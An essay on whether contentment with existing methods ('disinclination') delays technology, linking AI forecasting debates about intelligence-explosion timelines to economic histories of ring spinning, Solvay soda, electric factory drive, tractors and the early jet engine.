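# The argument that reluctance to adopt better methods holds technology back

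## What the argument says and how it entered AI forecasting

People and firms sometimes don't adopt a better method because they haven't heard of it or can't afford it. But sometimes they know about it and could have it, and keep their current method because it works well enough. According to the argument that reluctance holds technology back, if this contentment is common, a technology can arrive years or decades later than existing knowledge would allow, because too few people with the means to build it want it.

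Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) call this reluctance "disinclination", meaning a lack of will to build or adopt something that people could. They have listed it alongside more familiar obstacles, such as an end to the steady fall in the price of computing. If disinclination does slow progress, a forecast based only on computing power and good ideas will give too early a date.

The argument took its present shape from an objection made in July 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, had written MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* that May. It listed disinclination among the things that might slow progress. Shortly after a mathematics workshop that MIRI (2013) had announced for July 8 to 14, an online discussion of the workshop turned to Muehlhauser's forecast. A commenter rejected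 his obstacles one by one. On disinclination, the commenter asked for an example from any other industry of a revolutionary change that was close at hand and known to everyone, but that nobody pursued because what they had was "good enough". The commenter doubted that anyone would find one, because such restraint runs against human nature and the habits of entrepreneurs.

An example of this requires that everyone know about a better method and no one adopt it, so a single entrepreneur who adopts it rules the example out. Worse, if nobody ever tried the method, there would be little evidence that it could have worked. Weaker cases, in which many people who could have adopted a method did not do so until somebody eventually did, are much easier to find in history. These are enough for a forecaster, who needs to estimate when a change will happen.

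### Defeaters and speed bumps

The word "defeater" came into the debate from philosophy. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) broke into premises an argument that the statistician I. J. Good had made in 1965. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, which would do the same, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". In Chalmers's version, there will be AI at human level, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He attached the proviso "absent defeaters" to every step, and expected the first "within centuries" and each of the other two within decades.

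He defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacity to create intelligent systems, and he named disasters, disinclination and active prevention as defeaters. The definition is deliberately narrow, because counting every possible obstacle would have reduced his conclusion to the truism that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. If people turn out to be unable to build such machines at all, then one of his premises is false, and their inability does not count as a defeater.

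In a footnote, Chalmers gave the underlying theory of action, which is that someone who is able to do something, has enough motivation and is in reasonably favorable circumstances will do it. So when a capable agent doesn't act, either its motivation or its circumstances are inadequate. He called failures of motivation "motivational defeaters" and included disinclination and active prevention among them. He called disasters and resource shortages "situational defeaters". He admitted that the line between unfavorable circumstances and incapacity is blurry, and that a resource shortage could count as either.

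Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. Most humans might stop wanting to build such machines as the explosion drew closer. Governments might block the work by legal, financial or military means, though perhaps not forever. The machines themselves might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they saw that successors were not in their interest. Chalmers noted that a believer in the explosion could reply that it takes only one superhuman system that badly wants to create a greater one. He accepted this reply if that system came first, but if it came later, others might hold it in check. He also asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about prevention. Their consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, since holding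 back would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first.

Two years later the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agreed with Chalmers, calling disinclination "the most (but not very) likely defeater". For the rest of the paper he assumed it would not occur. His remarks on the point of no return suggest why he rated it low. He thought resisting technology or market forces was politically very hard, though not impossible, and cited the slow discussions on climate change as evidence. He expected a ban on research into general AI to be about as hard, and stopping the development of faster computers to be harder still.

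In a 2012 survey of the case for an intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called such obstacles "speed bumps", and Muehlhauser used the phrase again in his 2013 article. The new metaphor shifted the question to which decade AI will arrive in. A thirty-year hesitation hardly matters on Chalmers's timetable of centuries, but it could move a forecast from 2040 to 2070.

The MIRI article lists disinclination as one of eight possible disruptions. Three others would also slow progress: an end to Moore's law (the regular growth in computing power per dollar), the exhaustion of the easier discoveries, and the collapse of society. Most of the rest would speed it up, including a breakthrough in neuroscience and a "Sputnik moment" that set governments racing. Partly because he did not claim to know which of these would happen, or in what order, Muehlhauser gave a very wide forecast. He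 thought nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. He did not estimate how likely disinclination was or how many years of delay it would cause. He also slightly overstated his predecessors' position, since Chalmers had called motivational defeaters as a class the most likely, and that class includes governments forcibly stopping the work.

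### Fear and contentment

Muehlhauser, Chalmers and Hutter all thought people might lose the will to build AI through precautionary reluctance, which is holding back from an option because it seems dangerous or wrong. Muehlhauser explains that people may question whether it is wise to create machines more powerful than themselves. Chalmers imagined humanity deciding that an intelligence explosion would be a bad thing. Hutter was thinking about the politics of resisting a technology.

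The commenter instead attacked good-enough reluctance, which means passing over a better option because the present one satisfies. This misreads Muehlhauser, but Chalmers's definitions make the mistake understandable. His motivational defeaters cover "an absence of motivation or a contrary motivation", and a contented person lacks motivation without having anything against the new machine. *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers's answer to 26 commentaries on the paper, shortened the definition to "disinterest or deciding not to create successor systems". Disinterest is close to what the commenter had in mind. Neither Chalmers nor Muehlhauser developed the idea, and the first person to state it clearly was a critic who wanted to dismiss it.

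Fear and contentment would delay a technology in different ways. Frightened people can pass a law that binds those who are not frightened, but a contented firm doesn't bind anyone else, so one dissatisfied outsider with the money, equipment and skill to go ahead alone can end the delay. Reluctance from contentment should therefore matter most where only a few incumbents (firms or research groups already established with the present method) have those resources. The timing should differ too. Fear of AI should grow as the machines become more capable, whereas contentment depends on how well the current method is doing and may disappear once it stalls.

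The commenter answered the precautionary version separately, writing that nobody could slow or stop research on general AI because its component parts, such as machine learning and automated planning, were too profitable. The commenter compared banning them to outlawing fertilizer because someone might make a bomb from it. This argument is about enforcement and has no bearing on whether a satisfied industry would bother to look for something better, which is a question for the history of industry.

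### 2065 or the 2020s

The dispute over disinclination reflected very different forecasts for human-level AI. Muehlhauser's median estimate was about 2065, assuming science did not come to a general halt. The commenter expected human-level AI closer to 2025, and thought a "hard takeoff", an abrupt rise from there to far greater intelligence, was more likely than not during the 2020s.

Muehlhauser said that no published progress in AI had ever changed his estimate, because the field was advancing about as he expected. The only events that had changed it were the 2008 financial crisis and the near-total failure of elites to deal with its causes, which led him to expect less economic growth and so a slightly later date. He also took the hardware obstacles seriously. Single processors had stopped getting much faster around 2004, which forced programmers to split work across many processors at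 once. He also pressed the commenter on research into "dark silicon", the problem that power limits may keep parts of a chip switched off.

The commenter treated general AI as an engineering project that already had a design, OpenCog Prime, though it existed largely on paper. The commenter estimated that building it would take about ten years with the resources of the day, or fifteen with the extra 50% that software engineers usually allow. The field was so short of researchers and money, however, that new funding could bring the estimate back down to ten. The commenter expected engineers to stack chips in three dimensions or use more of them, and did not expect easy discoveries to run out, because better hardware keeps bringing harder problems within reach, as it had with chess. The commenter put little trust in experts, few of whom knew the specific problems of general AI, and described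 2065 as merely the midpoint of acceptable expert opinion. Muehlhauser replied that OpenCog looked unpromising to him and that he needed a practical way to bet on the apocalypse.

AI has since advanced much faster than a median of 2065 suggested, though not through OpenCog. This does not settle the dispute about reluctance, because Muehlhauser's median did not visibly depend on disinclination and the commenter gave disinclination almost no weight. Either of them could be right about the date even if he or she was wrong about how industries behave.

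### What a real example would need

The commenter's challenge is an empirical one, and people who take it up tend to reach for any invention that spread slowly. Most of those stories prove nothing, because slow spread has many causes. For a case to show good-enough reluctance, four things have to be true of the people who passed the option over:

1. They knew about it, and knew enough to see that it was promising.
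2. It was better for them, after they had paid the cost of changing.
3. They could get it. It was for sale, or within their power to build, and they had the money, the skills and the legal right.
4. They turned it down because they were content with what they had. Ignorance, poverty and fear do not count.

Popular examples of reluctance most often fail the requirement that the new option be better for the people who could adopt it. Whether it is better depends partly on the switching cost, which includes new equipment, retraining and output lost during the change. Suppose a printer has a press with ten years of life left. A new model would save $20,000 a year, but buying it, retraining the staff and closing the shop during the change would cost $250,000. Ten years of savings come to only $200,000, so it makes financial sense to keep the old press. If the change cost $100,000 instead, the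 printer would gain by switching, because the savings are worth about $154,000 today at 5% interest. A printer who knew this and could borrow the money but still did nothing would start to look reluctant.

A newcomer opening a shop across the street has no old press to give up and no staff to retrain, and must buy a press in any case. The new model can therefore be the right choice for the newcomer and the wrong one for the printer, even at the same prices and on the same day. Each choice has to be judged by what was better for the person deciding, given the costs that person faced and the information available then. An observer who sees only that one shop has modern equipment and the other does not might call the printer complacent without considering those costs.

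Contentment is the hardest of the four to establish. Reluctance leaves few records, and people who turn down an option usually give a respectable reason, such as cost or reliability. If the figures survive, a historian can work out whether the reason was sound. If the change would clearly have been profitable and the money was available, the historian can fairly infer reluctance. But that inference rests on ruling out other explanations, and it could be wrong if the historian has overlooked a cost.

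Reluctance can delay the use of a method that already works, or it can delay invention, when nobody does the research that would reveal whether a method works. The adoption lag, the time between a method being shown to work and its general use, measures the first kind of delay. Adoption is far easier to study than invention because somebody has already used the method, so its costs and output are on record, and one can ask whether others should have adopted it. Even then, a long adoption lag is a reason to look for reluctance but does not prove it, since part of the lag will be time spent learning and part will be time spent waiting for old equipment to wear out. With invention, the people who held back could know at most that an idea was promising. A laboratory that turns down a speculative project may be complacent or may be making a sensible bet with a limited budget, and we cannot tell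 which from the idea's later success.

In AI forecasting, a delay in using a technology differs from a delay in inventing one. If a hospital ignores a good diagnostic program, its patients benefit later, but the program already exists. When a research group is slow to adopt a technique that others have already shown to work, slow adoption also delays invention, because the discoveries that would have built on the technique come later.

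## Cotton mills, alkali works and factory power, 1870s to 1920s

In the late nineteenth century Britain lost its industrial lead to Germany and the United States, and for a long time historians blamed complacent businessmen. Much of their evidence came from cotton spinners and soda makers, many of whom kept old methods after rivals had moved to better ones. American manufacturers were also slow to replace steam power with electric motors. From the late 1960s, economists used cost figures to re-examine whether changing methods would have been profitable in the British cases.

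### When to scrap a working machine

The economist W. E. G. Salter gave the standard rule for replacing machines in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). An owner should keep an old machine as long as its running cost is below the full cost of a new one. Running cost covers labor, fuel, materials and repairs, and full cost adds the capital needed to buy the machine. The price paid for the old machine doesn't enter the comparison, because that money has been spent whether or not the owner replaces it.

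Suppose an old machine costs 10 to run for each unit it makes. A new one costs 7 to run plus 4 for capital, or 11 in all. The owner of the old machine is right to keep it, since 10 is less than 11. Somebody building a mill next door, who can buy either type, is right to buy the new one at 11, since the old type would cost 13 a unit, with 10 for running and 3 for capital.

An industry can go on using old machines for decades without anybody making a mistake. If machines last fifty years, the industry isn't growing and the machines' ages are evenly spread, then one in fifty wears out each year. Even if every buyer chooses the new type from today, it will make up only 40% of the total in twenty years. Firms' purchases for new plants are therefore a better test of reluctance than the machines they already own.

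### Mules and rings in Lancashire

The longest argument over reluctance concerns Lancashire, the county in northwest England that dominated British cotton manufacturing. Its mills spun most of their yarn on the mule, a machine that draws out and twists a few feet of yarn, then stops to wind it up. The ring frame, an American invention, twists and winds in one continuous motion. A ring spindle did the work of about one and a third mule spindles, and mills could staff ring frames with low-paid women instead of skilled, better-paid men.

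The United States had more ring spindles than mule spindles by 1870, and by 1905 rings made up 17.9 million of its 23.1 million spindles. In 1913 Britain still had 45.2 million mule spindles and only 10.4 million rings, or 19% of the total. The ring share was 54% in Germany and 46% in France. These counts come from *Lancashire in Decline* (Sandberg 1974), the main defense of the British mill owners.

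Few people criticized the industry's choice of machines while it was growing. Criticism increased after the First World War, when Lancashire's exports collapsed, and especially after 1933, when a posthumous book by the economist G. T. Jones appeared. Jones calculated that the industry became no more efficient between 1885 and 1910, but he had incorrectly joined two parts of a series of cloth prices. Sandberg reworked the calculation and found that efficiency had risen, though more slowly than in Massachusetts.

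Sandberg then compared the costs of the two machines for mills that were buying new ones. The comparison depended heavily on the fineness of the yarn, which spinners measure by its "count", the number of 840-yard lengths in a pound. Rings put more strain on the cotton, so for finer yarn they needed longer and more expensive fibers. For warp, the threads that run lengthwise in cloth, the extra cost of cotton was zero below a count of about 28 and reached roughly 2 cents a pound around 40. At that count, rings saved a British mill only about 1.5 cents a pound in other costs, so they should have paid for warp up to a count of a little under 40. For weft, the crosswise threads, they should have paid up to the low 40s. British mills did stop buying rings at about 40. In the United States, where mule spinners cost more, rings saved over 2 cents a pound at a count of 40 and around 3 cents at higher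 counts, and mills there bought them for much finer yarn. Because the same calculation explains what buyers did in both countries, it is hard to dismiss as an excuse for the British.

It is harder to say whether mills should also have replaced mules that still worked. Sandberg rearranged Salter's rule to calculate the return a mill would have earned by replacing them with ring spindles. In very coarse yarn, of count 10, a ring spindle saved 1.28 cents of labor a week, or 64 cents over a fifty-week year. After setting aside 18 cents a year for upkeep and obsolescence, the mill gained 46 cents a year on a spindle that cost $1.80, a return of about 26%. At a count of 40 the return was 21%, and an owner who turned down returns this high would look very reluctant to switch.

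But a mill that converted had other costs besides the new spindles. Sandberg allowed another $1.82 a spindle for a four-month shutdown, changes to the building and its machinery, and the loss on spare parts for the mules. This cut the return to about 12% for the coarsest yarn and 10% at a count of 40, and a mill that expected to run at three-quarters of capacity could hope for 8% at best. Leading spinning firms were paying 5 or 6% to borrow at the time. Sandberg admitted that his allowances were educated guesses, and that readers could treat them as the extra costs needed to make conversion unattractive. He concluded that the owners may have been too cautious, but that a wage cut of a few percent would have made up for the mistake.

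The American mills are a problem for this defense. Sandberg estimated that replacing a working mule earned almost the same return in the United States, where machinery was more expensive, as in Britain. Yet American owners scrapped far more mules. He thought steadier demand was part of the reason. Between 1885 and 1914, cotton consumption was below its previous peak in 20 years out of 30 in Britain, but in only 10 in the United States. This did not seem enough to him, so he also cited American employers' eagerness to get rid of the mule spinners' unions. He acknowledged that the alternative explanation was a difference in attitudes to technical change. Good-enough reluctance could have played a part here, though the sums at stake were small.

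William Lazonick (1981), in *Factor Costs and the Diffusion of Ring Spinning in Britain*, argued that Sandberg's analysis had serious problems. He agreed that managers had responded correctly to the costs they faced, but thought that they should have changed those costs. Ring yarn came on a wooden bobbin that weighed twice as much as the yarn and had to go back to the spinner. Each pound of yarn meant moving three pounds out and two pounds back, five times the load of yarn alone. American firms usually avoided this by spinning and weaving on one site, but most Lancashire firms did only one or the other. Sandberg had estimated that the labor saved by rings was worth five times the extra transport cost, but Lazonick found that it was worth less than 25% more than that cost. He thought that real entrepreneurs would have merged spinning with weaving to remove the problem.

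Gary Saxonhouse and Gavin Wright replied in 1984 with evidence from the records of British textile machinery makers. Japanese spinners used rings although most did not weave, while Russian and Canadian firms that did both kept buying mules. Lancashire makers also sold a ring frame that wound yarn onto light paper tubes. If transport had been such a burden, local spinners should have bought it, but very few did. Saxonhouse and Wright thought cotton quality mattered most, because the mule could make good yarn from poor fiber and let mills switch to whatever cotton was cheap. Tim Leunig later assembled price data to test this idea in *Can Profitable Arbitrage Opportunities in the Raw Cotton Market...* and found that such switching saved little.

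The best evidence on what firms bought comes from Leunig (2000), *New Answers to Old Questions*, a working paper later published as a journal article in 2001. Leunig pointed out that a spinner with weavers nearby can avoid transport costs without owning a loom. In Blackburn, every independent spinner he could place on a map had more than 20 weaving mills within half a mile. Oldham, by contrast, spun about 23 times as much yarn as it could weave.

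Leunig then estimated what each group had bought between 1880 and 1906 for spinning yarn below a count of 40. Rings made up 75% of the new spindles in firms that both spun and wove, 71% in districts with plenty of weavers, and 18% in Oldham. The figure for the weaving districts includes some firms that did both, so it probably overstates how often independent spinners there chose rings. But even if the combined firms owned half the capacity there and chose rings 75% of the time, the independent spinners must have chosen them about two-thirds of the time. So Lazonick was right that transport held back rings in Oldham, but firms elsewhere did not need to merge to adopt them. Merging was not an obvious route to profit either, as specialized companies generally did better than combined ones after 1900.

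Lancashire kept most of its remaining mules because of the kinds of yarn it sold. More than 40% of its yarn was finer than count 40, compared with 8% in the United States, and it exported a lot of yarn, which was cheaper to ship without bobbins. Even firms that wove their own yarn seldom used rings for weft, because mule weft could go straight into the shuttle of an ordinary loom, while ring weft had to be rewound first. Leunig calculated that removing the entire extra cost of transporting ring yarn would have cut the number of mule spindles by only 8%.

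Federico Ciliberto (2010), in *Were British Cotton Entrepreneurs Technologically Backward?*, checked the argument firm by firm, using trade directories from 1885 to 1910. Most of the firms that adopted rings were incumbents, and many began with a small number, which is consistent with replacing mules gradually. Firms that both spun and wove suddenly began adopting rings faster after 1902, the year the automatic loom became available in Britain. That loom needed the stronger ring yarn, so Ciliberto took the timing as a sign that owners understood how the two machines worked together.

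Lancashire's mill owners knew about rings and could buy them. Rings were not better for most of the yarn they spun, and where rings were better, owners usually bought them. Lancashire is therefore not an example of good-enough reluctance, which requires that the new option be better for those who pass it over. A possible exception is coarse yarn, where owners may have turned down a return of 10 or 12% by keeping their working mules. Even there, there is no evidence that they did so out of contentment.

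### Leblanc soda after Solvay

The charge of complacency is better supported in the soda industry. Makers of glass, soap and textiles needed soda ash (sodium carbonate), and for most of the nineteenth century they got it from the Leblanc process, which treated salt with sulfuric acid and then roasted the product with limestone and coal. British producers adopted the process after Britain repealed a prohibitive salt tax in 1823, and by mid-century they made more soda ash than the French, who had invented the process.

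In the 1860s the Belgian chemist Ernest Solvay developed a cheaper method of making alkali from brine, ammonia and carbon dioxide. Brunner, Mond & Co. brought it to Britain in the 1870s and was highly profitable by the 1880s. Most other British producers stayed with the older Leblanc process. In 1890, 45 Leblanc firms merged into the United Alkali Company, which tried to keep the process viable by cutting administration and distribution costs.

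Comparing only the cost of soda would make these firms look worse than they were, because a Leblanc works had a second product to sell. The first stage gave off hydrochloric acid. From 1868 the Deacon process turned this waste into chlorine, which went into bleaching powder. According to Chemistry Explained's *Nicolas Leblanc*, improvements of this kind prolonged the dominance of Leblanc soda. The Solvay process yielded no saleable chlorine.

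In the earlier example, suppose the old plant still costs 10 a unit to run but now earns 2 from a by-product, bleach. Its net running cost is 8, so its owner has even more reason to keep it when the full cost of the new plant is 11. Somebody building a new works with the old process would pay 8 plus 3 for capital, also 11, and so could reasonably choose either process. The advantage from bleach would disappear if its price fell, which became a real danger in the 1890s, when manufacturers began to make chlorine by passing an electric current through brine.

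In 1971 the economists Peter Lindert and Keith Trace estimated the profit that Leblanc producers had given up by not switching to the Solvay process. They concluded that the firms had kept the Leblanc process too long. Any such estimate depends on the price of bleach and the cost of building a new plant, probably on a different site. Rivals also needed a license while Solvay's patents were in force.

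In the later years, the soda makers meet more of the conditions than the spinners do. They could hardly have failed to know about the Solvay process, since Brunner, Mond was making money from it in the same country, and changing over would probably have been profitable. But they were probably not content, because satisfied firms would have had little reason to join a 45-firm merger against a successful rival. They seem instead to have been defending what they had already built. They also had less to gain from the new process than Brunner, Mond did, because any soda they made with it would have replaced soda they were already selling, which economists later named the replacement effect.

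The delay also hurt soda users less than it hurt the Leblanc firms. Brunner, Mond could use the Solvay process without waiting for its competitors, so its customers could buy Solvay soda decades before the last Leblanc works closed.

### Steam shafts and electric motors

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each floor near the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Warren Devine (1983) reports in *From Shafts to Wires* that all the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and that turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could also stop the whole factory.

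American manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Yet in 1899 motors still provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. The share reached 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. Electric motors had obvious attractions but took almost half a century to win most of the market, so factory owners appear to have been very slow to adopt them.

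Electric motors at first offered little to factories that already ran on steam. Those that switched usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts and belts in place. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper for users of small amounts of power, but that steam was still cheaper for large plants. Ulrich Wengenroth, in *How They Won the Market*, likewise found that electricity could hardly compete with established steam power on energy cost, and had a chance only where it did something steam could not easily do.

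During the 1890s some factories adopted "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Owners could shut down one department and keep the others running. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was less than 1% of total cost, too little to justify rebuilding a factory.

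The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under shafts, and use overhead cranes where the shafts and belts had been. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers who often found that electric drive raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These manufacturers had chosen to electrify and were pleased with the result, so the average factory may have gained less.

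An owner often needed a different building to get the full benefit of electricity. The economic historian Paul David made this point widely known in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. As History News Network summarizes it, steam had led manufacturers to build factories with many floors around a central engine, with belts that all ran at the same speed. In a longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared the slow payoff from electricity with the disappointing productivity gains from computers in his own time.

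Salter's rule applies to buildings as well as machines. If a new electric factory gets 25% more output from the same workers, its labor cost per unit is a fifth lower. But the owner of a sound old factory has already paid for the walls and the engine, so moving makes sense only if the saving in labor and other running costs exceeds the capital cost of the new building, motors and wiring. The choice is much easier for a manufacturer who needs a new factory anyway, because he must pay for a building either way.

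Several manufacturers in that position chose electricity early. In 1893 the owners of a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, accepted a proposal from General Electric for 17 motors, each driving a group of machines, although it was the most expensive bid they received. Four years later the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with shops in six wings, which would have been very awkward to power with shafts from a central engine. Devine gives examples like these but no count of what all new factories installed, so the evidence is weaker than it is for cotton spindles.

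For much of the delay, owners also had no good reason to think unit drive was better. In the 1890s most engineers advised against giving any but the largest machines their own motors. Machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so one motor driving them could be fairly small. Separate motors had to cover each machine's maximum, and often needed five to seven times the total capacity. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to prevail for nearly all large tools, but some engineers were still defending group drive in 1926.

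The timing of the productivity gains fits the view that factories had to be reorganized first. In American manufacturing, output per hour of work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, then rose by about half between 1919 and 1929. Electric drive was one of several changes in those years, so it can't account for all of the gains.

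Some of the delay may still have come from habit. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding complained that manufacturers did not yet see electricity as a way to distribute power inside their plants. If he was right, they had not recognized the better option, which is different from recognizing it and being content without it. Contentment is more plausible in stragglers such as a Maine shoe factory that was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962, more than half a century after the alternative had become familiar. Even its owners may have had a sound building and no good reason to pay for another.

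## Tractors, jet engines and steel furnaces, 1920s to 1960s

American farmers gave up horses even more slowly than American factories gave up steam. According to census figures in Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), the share of farms with a tractor was 3.6% in 1920, 13.5% in 1930, 23.1% in 1940 and 46.9% in 1950, and it passed 80% only in the late 1960s. The jet engine and the oxygen steel furnace spread faster, but critics have blamed large, expert organizations for delaying them.

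### Why farmers kept their horses

Judging by prices, farmers seem to have been slow to buy tractors. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought far fewer in the 1920s. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that in the Corn Belt in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, there was another who should have bought one but hadn't.

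Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, asked whether farmers who cared only about profit would have been just as slow to adopt tractors. The farmers in their model have no habits to break, nothing to learn and no trouble renting equipment. Each year they choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labor and land at current prices. If horse power becomes 1% more expensive relative to tractor power, they use about 5.5% more tractor power relative to horse power. Working with horses takes more labor, so they also shift toward tractors when wages rise.

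Real farm wages were much the same in 1930 as in 1910. They halved over the next four years and did not rise sharply until the 1940s, when they doubled. So from 1910 to 1940, farmers had little reason to save labor. Tractors were also improving. Manuelli and Seshadri used the prices and features of almost every model on sale to estimate that average quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. A farmer who paid the 1920 price in 1950 got a much better tractor.

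With actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model closely matched the number of tractors on American farms from 1910 to 1960, including the slow start and the surge after 1940. With only wages held at their 1910 level, it gave about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With only tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it gave far too few in every decade.

This match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's settings to reproduce the numbers of tractors and horses, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960. They estimated others from the mix of tractors and horses that farmers used in between. The model also tracked farm employment and land prices fairly well, though they had not designed it to do so. It can explain the overall pace of adoption without reluctance, but some individual farmers may still have been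 reluctant.

The history of the machines supports the same explanation. Early tractors could plow, but they couldn't cultivate between rows of growing crops. The McCormick-Deering Farmall, the first that could, came out in 1924. Farmers bought improved designs quickly. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall rose from 38% of sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940. Allis-Chalmers put rubber tires on its new models in 1932, and by 1938, 95% of new American tractors had them. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules, mostly because tractors could not yet do every job.

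Horses also became cheaper as tractors displaced them. By 1925 the real price of a mature horse was less than half what it had been in 1915, and feed prices had fallen too. Olmstead and Rhode think this helps explain the delay, especially in the South. Manuelli and Seshadri disagree. When they held horse prices at their 1910 level in their model, the results hardly changed, because the animal itself was a small part of the cost of working with horses. Both explanations are about cost, and either could be true without farmers having been complacent.

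As with cotton spindles, new purchases are a better test of reluctance than the existing stock. In 1925 only 7.4% of farms had a tractor, but by the middle of that decade horses made up only 15 to 30% of the pulling power farmers were adding, except in the worst years of the Depression. Horse breeders had anticipated the shift. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys) typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade after 1915.

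Farmers knew about tractors, but for many of them a tractor was not the better choice until the 1930s or later. Some who would have gained from one could not borrow the money, which explains part of the gap that Clarke found. Olmstead and Rhode do report one real source of reluctance, farmers' affection for their horses. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, and only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Olmstead and Rhode think this affection must have slowed the replacement of animals somewhat, but it did not necessarily stop farmers from buying tractors.

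### The engine that theory favored

Any farmer with the money could buy a tractor and see it work, but before the late 1930s the case for a jet engine rested on calculations. The jet engine is therefore a closer match than the tractor to the 2013 challenge to name a breakthrough that everyone could see coming and nobody pursued.

In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases where the present method still works well, but theory implies that it will fail under future conditions or that another method will do much better. Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, explains how this applied to aircraft. By 1930, research in aerodynamics suggested that propellers would lose much of their efficiency at very high speeds. A turbojet, which pushes an aircraft forward with a stream of hot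 gas, would become more efficient at higher speeds.

The aircraft of 1930 were far too slow for this to trouble an engine maker's customers. A presumptive anomaly therefore warns incumbents without giving them an immediate reason to act, and they may also miss the warning. Constant argued that the handful of people who created the turbojet did so because they knew the aerodynamics and came from outside the engine industry. If he was right, some engine makers did not see the idea's promise, so their inaction came from ignorance rather than contentment.

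Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, was one of those outsiders. In *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (1945), a lecture to mechanical engineers, he recalled that he first wrote about jet propulsion and gas turbines as a cadet in 1928. About eighteen months later he thought of combining them, and he applied for a patent in January 1930.

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Only the work left over is useful, so small losses matter a lot. Suppose a perfect compressor would need 100 units of work and a perfect turbine would supply 200. If both are 80% efficient, the compressor takes 125 and the turbine supplies 160, which leaves 35. If both are 65% efficient, the compressor takes 154 and the turbine supplies 130, so the engine can't keep itself turning. Hotter gas would let the turbine supply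 more work, but the metals of the day limited the temperature.

Most engineers took the low efficiencies of existing machines for granted. Whittle thought he could improve them, and he saw that an aircraft would make the problem easier. Cold air at high altitude takes less work to compress, and the aircraft's forward motion would do some of the compressing. The turbine would also have to extract only enough energy to drive the compressor, and the rest would leave in the jet, avoiding the turbine's losses.

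### Six years without a backer

The Air Ministry turned Whittle down, saying the practical difficulties of a gas turbine were too great. In 1930 he approached several firms, and most agreed with the ministry. He thought the industrial depression probably also made it a bad time to offer them an expensive idea.

According to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002), the ministry was already funding work on another turbine at its own laboratory under A. A. Griffith, who wanted to use it to drive a propeller. Griffith was also the expert who assessed Whittle's proposal, and *Early years*, a biographical page on a website devoted to Whittle, accuses him of protecting his own project. Whatever his motives, the ministry was paying him to work on a turbine, so it can't have thought turbines were hopeless.

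But it did not pursue Griffith's turbine for long. The laboratory's research on gas turbines for aircraft lapsed and resumed only in 1936, after Whittle had found private backers. This lapse is better evidence of contentment than the refusal, because a ministry that had merely preferred a different turbine would have kept working on it. A letter in IMechE's *Readers letters* quotes the Under-Secretary of State for Air as saying in 1934 that research had given no sign that jet propulsion could be "a serious competitor to the airscrew engine combination".

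Ignorance of the proposal is a poor excuse for not adopting it. The ministry did not ask for secrecy, so the patent was published in April 1931. The University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* records that the German Trade Commission in London bought copies, which went to German research institutes and engine makers. Over the next few years, no established engine maker in Britain or Germany took up the design. Whittle lost hope and let the patent lapse in 1935 by not paying the renewal fee.

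That May two former air force officers, Rolf Dudley-Williams and J. C. B. Tinling, offered to help Whittle start again. They found investment bankers, who hired a consulting engineer to check the idea and received a wholly favorable report. In March 1936 the bankers and the inventors formed a company, Power Jets, with an initial £2,000. The Air Ministry was now mildly helpful. It held some of Whittle's shares in the company through a trust, and it let him spend an extra year at Cambridge, which Whittle described as a way to let him work on the engine.

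The engine first ran on April 12, 1937. In the early tests it accelerated out of control several times, and people nearby ran away. Whittle had assumed that the compressor would be 80% efficient, when the general view was that he would be lucky to get 65%. The compressor fell far short of what he expected, and the fuel burned badly. After months of changes the engine reached 13,600 revolutions a minute, but he had designed it for 17,750. The tests showed that a turbojet could run, and that the skeptics had been right about how hard it would be to make a good one.

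In Germany, Hans von Ohain, a physicist at the University of Göttingen, took his own turbojet design to Ernst Heinkel in 1936. Heinkel built aircraft, so he had no engine business to protect. In late August 1939, days before the war began, his jet became the first turbojet aircraft to fly. Whittle's engine first flew on May 15, 1941.

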